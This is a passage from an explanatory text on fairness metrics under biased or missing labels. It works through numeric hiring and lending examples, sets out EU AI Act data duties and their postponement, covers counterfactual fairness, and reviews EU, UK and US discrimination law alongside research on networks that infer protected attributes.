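| Several annotators for each case | disagreement that is more common in one group | mistakes that most annotators make |
| A second outcome measure | a label that stands for the wrong thing | bias that affects both measures |
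| Label bias that the researcher adds | how a method reacts to a known error | bias that was already in the labels |

Independent relabelling gives the most direct answer, but only if the sample includes people with negative labels. In the original hiring example, an expert who reviewed group B's 30 "hire" labels would find no mistakes. An expert who reviewed a random 35 of its 70 "reject" labels would expect to find about ten qualified people. Doubling that gives an estimate of 20 wrongly rejected people in the whole group, so the developer can estimate the label copier's real true positive rate as 30 out of 50. Reviewing only the labels that an audit flags would take less work, but it would miss any mistake the audit's networks had learned to copy. The new labellers should not see the old labels or, where possible, the person's group.

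Having several people annotate each photograph is useful when no expert's answer can be treated as definitive. IMA++ has two to five masks for each photograph, some tight and some loose, so a researcher can measure whether photographs of one skin tone get more loose masks. Combining the masks by majority vote would hide any such difference.

Checking a second outcome revealed the problem in the health-care program, and Ceccon and colleagues advise practitioners to look for several possible target labels and evaluate each. Disagreement between two measures shows that the choice of label matters, but not which measure is wrong. Arrest records and victims' reports, for example, can both be incomplete in different ways. Still, it is easier to settle what each measure leaves out than whether a dataset is fair.

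Of these designs, only adding label bias lets the researcher know the correct answer for every case, at least relative to the starting labels. The results depend on the kind of bias added. Random flips are the most favourable case for equal opportunity, so a method that handles them may still fail on systematic bias, such as shrunken masks or a rule about colleges. A convincing test would include both random and systematic bias.

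### People whose outcome nobody recorded

Some labels are missing rather than wrong. A bank, for example, can find out whether someone repays only by lending to them. Researchers call the labels in such data selective, because earlier decisions determined who has one.

Suppose a bank has 100 past applicants from group B. It lent to 40 of them, and 30 repaid. A new classifier would approve 25 of those 30, so its measured true positive rate is 83%. It would also approve 10 of the 60 people whom the bank turned down. Nobody knows which of those 60 would have repaid. The classifier's actual true positive rate could be as high as 88% (35 of 40), if only the 10 it approves would have repaid, or as low as 31% (25 of 80), if only the other 50 would have. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

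The bank could find out by lending to a few randomly chosen people it would normally reject. If half of them repaid, whether or not the classifier approved them, the real rate would be about 30 out of 60, or 50%. Differences between loan officers can provide some of the same information. If applicants are assigned to officers at random, a lenient officer's customers include people a strict one would have refused.

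Blum and Stangl model a simpler case, in which some of group B's positive examples are missing from the file but every remaining label is correct. If 30 of the 50 qualified people in group B never appear, the file has 20 qualified and 50 unqualified people from that group. Equal opportunity and equalized odds can recover the best rule, subject to a similar inequality. Demographic parity cannot recover it, because the best rule accepts half of group A's file but only 29% of group B's. A developer who knows that both groups have the same share of qualified people can also correct the file by giving each of the 20 qualified people a weight of 2.5, so that they count as 50.

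That correction fails when errors offset each other. Suppose group B has 80 applicants, 20 of them qualified. If 40 of the 60 unqualified applicants drop out of the file and the managers label half of the qualified ones "reject", the file has 40 people, 10 of them with positive labels. That is 25%, the same as the original share of qualified applicants, so comparing base rates would not detect either error and the weights would stay at 1.

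### What the EU AI Act asks of data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must have suitable practices for labelling and for stating their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the system's purpose, represent the people it will be used on well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible.

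Article 10's clause about assumptions is the most relevant to the problem in the health-care program. A provider that had to write "cost represents illness" would at least be making a claim that others could challenge. But the article does not name a fairness metric, specify how many errors are acceptable or require anyone to relabel a test set. Ceccon and colleagues criticize EU rules for leaving the practical work of finding and reducing bias undefined.

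These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

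Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

The same regulation makes it easier to look for bias in the meantime. Checking labels by group requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity or health, which EU law normally restricts. A new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission to organizations that use those systems and to developers of other AI systems. An auditor can use the data to find out which group a person belongs to, but not whether the person's label is right.

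## Criteria that do not treat the labels as correct

Checking labels is slow, and sometimes nobody can determine the correct label. A developer can instead choose a fairness criterion that doesn't use the labels. Demographic parity and its conditional version compare how often each group receives a positive decision. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. A classifier that reproduces every label can fail all of these tests. However, a developer who uses them has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable.

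### Shares of rejections and acceptances

To check demographic parity, an evaluator needs to know only each person's group and the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, recommend reporting the result in a form close to a comparison that European judges already make. The evaluator calculates a group's share of all the people rejected and its share of all the people accepted. If the group's share of rejections is larger, there is demographic disparity. Subtracting one share from the other gives its size:

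demographic disparity for B = B's share of rejections − B's share of acceptances

In the hiring example, the label copier repeats every decision the managers made. It rejects 50 applicants from group A and 70 from group B, and accepts 50 from A and 30 from B. Group B therefore makes up 58.3% of the rejections (70/120) and 37.5% of the acceptances (30/80), a disparity of 20.8 percentage points. The qualification classifier accepts 50 people from each group, so its disparity is zero.

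The disparity is zero exactly when the selection rates are equal, but its size also depends on how large the group is. If B makes up a share π of the applicants, the groups' selection rates are s_A and s_B, and the overall selection rate is s, then

demographic disparity for B = π(1 − π)(s_A − s_B) / (s(1 − s))

Suppose 990 applicants come from A and 10 from B, with the same selection rates as before, 50% and 30%. Group B then has 7 of the 502 rejections and 3 of the 498 acceptances, so the disparity is only 0.8 points. An evaluator who reports on a small minority should therefore also give the selection rates.

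European courts have sometimes used a test that is much harder on minorities, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. A group passes this threshold for a complaint only if it makes up more than half of the people a rule disadvantages and less than half of the people it doesn't. The test made sense in early sex discrimination cases because women were about half of the population. But suppose a company has 100 White and 10 Black employees, and a new rule disadvantages 10 people from each group. Black employees are not a majority of the people disadvantaged, so a court using this test would find nothing wrong, even though the rule harms 100% of Black employees and 10% of White employees. The demographic disparity is 50 points, because Black employees are half of the people the rule disadvantages and none of the people it doesn't.

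### Conditioning on a relevant difference

An employer may reply that its groups differ in something relevant to the job, such as experience. Conditional demographic disparity allows for this. The evaluator sorts people into strata, such as ranges of experience, calculates the disparity within each stratum, and averages the results, weighting each by the number of people in the stratum:

conditional disparity = (n₁ × disparity₁ + n₂ × disparity₂ + …) / n

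Here n₁ is the number of people in the first stratum and n is the total. The table splits the 200 applicants by experience.

| Experience | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | B's share of rejections | B's share of acceptances | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five years | 40 of 60 | 20 of 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 points |
| Five years or less | 10 of 40 | 10 of 70 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7 points |
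| Everyone | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 58.3% | 37.5% | 20.8 points |

The upper stratum has 90 people and the lower one has 110, so the conditional disparity is (90 × 0 + 110 × 16.7) / 200 = 9.2 points. This is less than half of the original disparity, although the label copier still rejects the same 20 qualified people. The average also does not show that the remaining disparity comes entirely from the lower stratum. The label copier accepts two thirds of each group among experienced applicants, but 25% of A and 14% of B among the others.

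Conditioning on another variable could remove the disparity altogether. Suppose 80 people in A and 40 in B received high interview scores. The label copier accepts 48 and 24 of them, which is 60% in both groups. It accepts 2 of the 20 low scorers in A and 6 of the 60 in B, which is 10% in both, so the conditional disparity is zero. But if the managers who made the hiring decisions also gave the interview scores, the scores may reflect the same prejudice. An expert who knew which applicants were qualified would find that, among those 100 qualified people, B makes up 100% of the 20 rejections and 37.5% of the 80 acceptances, a disparity of 62.5 points.

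The same decisions can produce a disparity of 0, 9.2, 20.8 or 62.5 points, depending on which people the evaluator compares. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* points out that equalized odds is demographic parity conditioned on the label. An evaluator who conditions on a variable that the managers' prejudice has shaped is partly trusting the labels again.

### Who chooses the condition

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the method with graduate admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley. In the six departments they examine, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted. But women had applied in greater numbers to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Conditional on department, women made up 40% of rejections and 42% of admissions, so the small remaining disparity was against men.

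Conditioning on department seems reasonable, because an English department cannot admit someone who applied to study engineering. Doing so addresses the charge that departments preferred men to women with similar applications, but it does not explain why the subjects women preferred had fewer places per applicant, which someone might also consider unfair.

Choosing the condition therefore means judging which causes of inequality an institution may rely on. Wachter and colleagues want courts to make that judgement case by case, and to decide how much disparity is too much. They offer the calculation as evidence for judges and an early warning for companies, and say it cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal. They worry that developers would otherwise settle these questions by default when they write the software.

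Before a case reaches court, though, the developer usually chooses the condition. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* acknowledges that developers may pick conditions that make their system look good. It proposes publishing the condition along with the figures, so that regulators and the people affected can object. This helps only if they can also test other conditions, which requires access to the data.

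An evaluator who searches every combination of experience, degree and region will also probably find a stratum with a large disparity by chance, even if the system is fair. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over all strata, unless there was good reason to suspect a particular one before seeing the figures. In the Berkeley data, the largest disparity was in a department where only 108 of the 933 applicants were women.

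In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers under fairness constraints and used conditional demographic disparity to study whether the constraints left room for this kind of judgement by a court. They describe their results as preliminary and call for more case studies.

### Counterfactual fairness

Both versions of demographic parity compare groups. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns a single person. For someone in group B with features x, it requires

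P(Ŷ_A = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ_B = 1 | X = x, G = B)

where Ŷ_A is the prediction the classifier would have made if this person had belonged to group A, and Ŷ_B is the one it makes for them as a member of group B. Changing the entry for "group" in the person's file is not enough, because belonging to a different group might also have changed their schooling, income or experience. The evaluator needs a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership affects the other features.

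Suppose a classifier accepts everyone with at least five years of experience, and applicants from group B have three years less on average than those from A. One analyst believes that discrimination by earlier employers caused the whole difference. To test the decision about a woman from group B with three years of experience, the analyst

1. uses the model to work out what she would have without the effect of her group, 3 + 3 = 6 years,
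2. changes her group to A and recalculates her features, which gives six years of experience, and
3. runs the classifier on the new features.

The classifier rejects her now but would have accepted her as a member of group A, so it violates counterfactual fairness. A second analyst believes that discrimination caused only one year of the difference, and that the other two arose because the company advertised to group B mainly at universities and so drew younger applicants from that group. Under this model, she would have had four years of experience as a member of group A. The classifier would reject her either way, so her case shows no violation.

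Both models fit the company's records of group and experience. Data on age would help the analysts choose between them, but they could then disagree about something else, such as why members of group B had changed jobs more often. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, object that fairness researchers often assume the true causal structure is known, when in practice it rarely is.

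More complex versions of the criterion let the evaluator accept some effects of group membership and reject others. For example, an evaluator might accept differences from the subjects people chose to study, but not from discrimination by earlier employers. This requires the same judgement as choosing what to condition on when measuring demographic disparity, but the evaluator must also estimate each effect.

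Counterfactual fairness correctly rules out the label copier if the managers would have hired the 20 rejected people had they belonged to group A. But a developer could establish this only by modelling how the managers made their decisions, which the file does not record.

### Equal rates with bad decisions

A criterion that ignores the labels also ignores whatever correct information they contain. Suppose an employer hires the 50 qualified applicants in group A and then picks 50 people from group B at random. The selection rates are equal, so the demographic disparity is zero. But about half of the people hired from B are unqualified, and about 25 of the group's 50 qualified applicants are rejected. The label copier had a disparity of 20.8 points but rejected only 20 of them.

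Measuring equal opportunity would reveal this failure even with the managers' biased labels. The random choice would accept about 15 of the 30 people in B whom the managers labelled "hire", so the true positive rate would be 50% in B, compared with 100% in A. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can reveal different mistakes, so a developer has reason to measure both. The employer could also satisfy demographic parity by levelling down, which would mean hiring 30 people from each group and rejecting 20 qualified people in A.

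Equal selection rates can harm the people they are supposed to help. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second could repay. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To raise the second rate to 80%, it would have to lend to 200 people who would default. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, which generally favours bias-transforming metrics, warns that if past discrimination has left a group with lower salaries, lending to people who cannot repay may push more of its members into bankruptcy.

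In the hiring example, by contrast, raising group B's selection rate from 30% to 50% could add 20 people who are qualified for the job. Both examples start with a 20-point difference in selection rates. Whether parity would help or harm depends on whether the people it adds are really qualified, and the biased labels don't provide that information.

### Unjust causes and equal rates

One response is to require demographic parity whenever injustice caused the difference between groups. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines this idea by distinguishing a person's potential at birth, the abilities they develop, and the records an institution sees. "Life's bias" is a mismatch between potential and abilities, which can arise when one group's parents cannot afford to support their children through unpaid internships. "Measurement bias" is a mismatch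 between abilities and records, such as when a test underrates one group's verbal skills. A natural rule would require demographic parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and their records differ because of measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias.

Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule with two counterexamples. In one, discrimination keeps a group poor, so its members live near factories whose pollution causes a severe disorder in unborn children. Treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with regular migraines. As an illustration, suppose the disorder affects 20 of 1,000 pregnancies in this group and 10 of 1,000 in another. Doctors with a perfect test would treat only the affected pregnancies. To equalize the treatment rates, they would have to leave sick children untreated in the first group or give healthy children migraines in the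 second. Either change would make someone worse off and help nobody, even though the difference between the groups is plainly unjust.

This example works because the treatment harms anyone who doesn't need it. Most people who apply for a job want it, so the argument against parity in hiring is weaker. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many other benefits, such as a place at a university that is too demanding, also harm some of the people who receive them.

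Their other counterexample involves no injustice. After a flood, rescuers can save more people by sending drones to the crowded city than to the suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, only because people mildly prefer to live near others like themselves. If the rescuers only maximize lives saved, people in the city group are ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires making the chances of rescue somewhat more equal, even if fewer people are saved. They admit that this example is less robust than the medical one, and anyone who thinks rescuers should save as many people as possible will reject it.

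If the counterexamples are right, a developer choosing whether to equalize decisions has to consider both what caused the difference and how the decision affects each person who receives it.

### The argument from EU law

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU law gives organizations a reason to prefer bias-transforming metrics. EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for employees, for example, excludes more women than men.

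The argument depends on a distinction between formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, and substantive equality, which also takes account of the unequal positions from which people start. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conclude from legal scholarship and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice that the purpose of EU non-discrimination law is substantive equality.

England's 2020 exam results illustrate the argument that formal equality is not enough. Pupils could not sit exams because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator designed an algorithm that fitted each school's grades to its past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak results received lower grades than they deserved. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions. This corrected the algorithm's treatment of individual pupils, but not the unequal education behind the schools'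 past results.

In a lawsuit over indirect discrimination, the claimant first has to show that an organization's rule disadvantages a protected group. The organization then has to either dispute this or justify the rule by showing that it is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

An accurate classifier that satisfies a bias-preserving metric will often reproduce the inequality in its training data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that a claimant could therefore complete the first stage just by showing that past decisions in the field were unequal. The organization would then struggle to show that its choice of metric was necessary, because the claimant could point to a bias-transforming metric as a less harmful alternative.

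"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" treats bias-preserving metrics as sufficient where the correct labels can be known exactly, as with a biopsy result, or where a court has already accepted the disparity as justified. It does not claim that equal opportunity or equalized odds is illegal in the EU, and it recommends testing with both bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics. Its advice concerns systems that make decisions about people in fields with a record of unjustified inequality, where an organization should prepare its justification before anyone sues.

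The argument has weak points. It relies on a hypothetical lawsuit, and the paper acknowledges that EU law contains no clear general duty to prevent inequality in advance. It also extends to a new classifier only if that classifier closely copies past decisions, and the qualification classifier satisfies equal opportunity without doing so. A footnote applies the same reasoning to classifiers trained without a fairness metric, which suggests that the legal risk comes mainly from reproducing unequal decisions and only indirectly from the metric.

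### The limits on positive action

Changing those decisions also carries a legal risk. Müller (2023), in *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'*, argues that group fairness metrics resemble quotas. Suppose two applicants from different groups both score 0.6 and would both have been accepted. If a developer changes the threshold to 0.7 for one group and 0.5 for the other, only one of them gets the job, and the other could complain of unequal treatment.

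EU law calls measures that favour a disadvantaged group "positive action" and allows them within limits. Müller draws these limits from three cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke*, the Court of Justice rejected a strict quota because it pursued equal results, but in *Marschall* it accepted a flexible one that pursued equal chances. In *Badeck*, it allowed an employer to give women priority in areas where they were under-represented, provided that the candidates were equally qualified and someone objectively assessed each candidate's personal situation.

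Pure demographic parity fits these conditions poorly because it ignores qualifications. Conditional demographic parity fits better if the variables it conditions on measure qualifications well. The requirement to assess each person is harder for automated systems to meet, and Müller suggests that a human may have to make the final decision. In *Badeck*, however, the court also allowed fixed quotas for training places and job interviews, since these only give people access to the labour market. An employer may therefore have more freedom when using a classifier to choose whom to interview than whom to hire.

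Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that many fairness interventions prevent discrimination and so are not positive action, and that calling them positive action mistakenly treats the unadjusted system as neutral. The hiring example supports them. An employer that accepts the 20 qualified people whom its managers wronged is correcting an error, and nobody in group A had a better claim to those places. But at a company where group B really had only 30 qualified applicants, accepting another 20 to reach parity would give group B preference. The two companies' files would look the same, so a lawyer could not classify the intervention without knowing whether the labels were right.

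### A British proposal based on estimation error

UK law has similar roots but is stricter on direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson emphasize that English law offers no general defence for it, even when the motive is good. A lower threshold for one sex could therefore be unlawful even if it improved fairness, unless a specific exception applied. Deleting the protected attribute does not remove this risk, because courts also treat the use of criteria that correspond exactly to the attribute as direct discrimination. The state retirement age was such a criterion when it differed between men and women.

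Sargeant and Magnusson also object to treating every difference in outcomes as a sign of discrimination. The law sometimes accepts a real difference between groups. British lenders, for example, may use age to price risk. In such cases, they say, forcing equal results could harm the protected group and would probably be unlawful. The law also overrides some real differences, and since 2012 EU insurers have not been allowed to charge different premiums based on sex, even where the statistics show that men and women have different risks.

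They propose a criterion called conditional estimation parity. A person's estimation error is the probability the classifier gives minus the true probability:

error = estimated probability − true probability

Among people who are alike in the legitimate features, the average error must be the same in every group. In the hiring example, 50% of each group is qualified. The label copier's average estimate is 50% for group A, an error of zero, and 30% for group B, an error of −20 points, so it fails. If only 30% of group B were qualified, the copier's average error would be zero in both groups and it would pass.

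That is the right answer in both cases. Equal opportunity and demographic parity cannot give it, because each gives the same answer both times. If the groups are alike after accounting for the legitimate features, the new criterion amounts to conditional demographic parity. Demographic parity is then best understood as a substitute for it that works when the groups have no real differences.

Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that nobody observes the true probabilities. They define what a developer should measure, but measuring it requires new labels or a second outcome, which is the same evidence needed to check the original labels.

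### Networks that infer sex to equalize decisions

A penalty for violating demographic parity can still influence a network that can fit every label. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) investigated how networks respond to such a penalty. A network could learn features that reveal nothing about a person's group, or it could infer the person's group and apply a different standard to each group without being instructed to.

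They took nine of the labels in CelebA, such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They used each label as the prediction task with each of the others as the protected attribute, which made 72 combinations. For each combination, they trained networks at twelve penalty strengths. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the numbers in its last layer.

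A stronger penalty was associated with more accurate predictions of the protected attribute in 71 of the 72 combinations, and the association was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called someone attractive, the strongest penalties raised the accuracy of predicting sex by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

An earlier theorem by Lipton and colleagues helps explain this result. It shows that the most accurate classifier within a given limit on demographic disparity uses a separate threshold for each group. A network trained for both accuracy and equal selection rates therefore benefits from information about which group a person belongs to.

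To test whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that used it explicitly. It had an extra output for the group, which they combined with the output for the decision. OxonFair later used a similar method. With suitable weights on the two outputs, the second network matched a penalized network's decisions about as closely as a retrained copy of the penalized network did.

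They then changed only the group output, replacing each person's value with a typical value for the other sex. For the fairest networks on the "attractive" task, this changed the decision for about 30% of people. Retraining a network from a different random starting point changed about 7% of decisions. A method that alters the training labels to equalize the groups gave a similar result, with up to 35% of decisions changing.

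The evidence is weaker for the "smiling" task. The penalty reduced the difference in selection rates only from about 15 points to 10, and few decisions changed, so Lohaus and colleagues could not tell whether the network treated the sexes differently. Even on the "attractive" task, they could not prove that a particular person had received a different decision because of sex, since retraining alone changes some decisions. They also did not test methods that try to remove all information about the group from a network.

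When Lohaus and colleagues required an 80% cut in demographic disparity, the open version achieved this for all eight labels they tried with sex as the protected attribute, while the penalty did so for only one. A developer could also adjust the open version without retraining the network.

### Disparate treatment in US law

In the United States, treating people differently because of a protected attribute is called disparate treatment. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group.

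Lohaus and colleagues argue that their open version would clearly break this rule, because it infers a person's group and moves the cutoff. They conclude that the penalized networks are probably unlawful in many settings too, because they behave in the same way. A court might, however, give more weight to how a developer built the system than to how it behaves. Lohaus and colleagues limit their claim to some fairness methods on some datasets.

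Their finding weakens an apparent legal distinction between adjusting thresholds after training and applying fairness methods before or during it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court held that an employer may consider racial disparities while designing a test but generally may not alter the results afterwards on the basis of race. Müller infers that courts would be harder on thresholds adjusted after training than on the earlier methods, though most of those would probably be illegal as well. If a penalty during training leads a network to adjust its own cutoffs by sex, the effect on applicants is much the same as if the cutoffs had been adjusted afterwards.

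Lohaus and colleagues called for legal reform to explicitly allow fairness methods, but US policy has since moved the opposite way. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. The order did not repeal Title VII, so private claims remained possible, but it reduced the pressure on employers to look for unequal selection rates.
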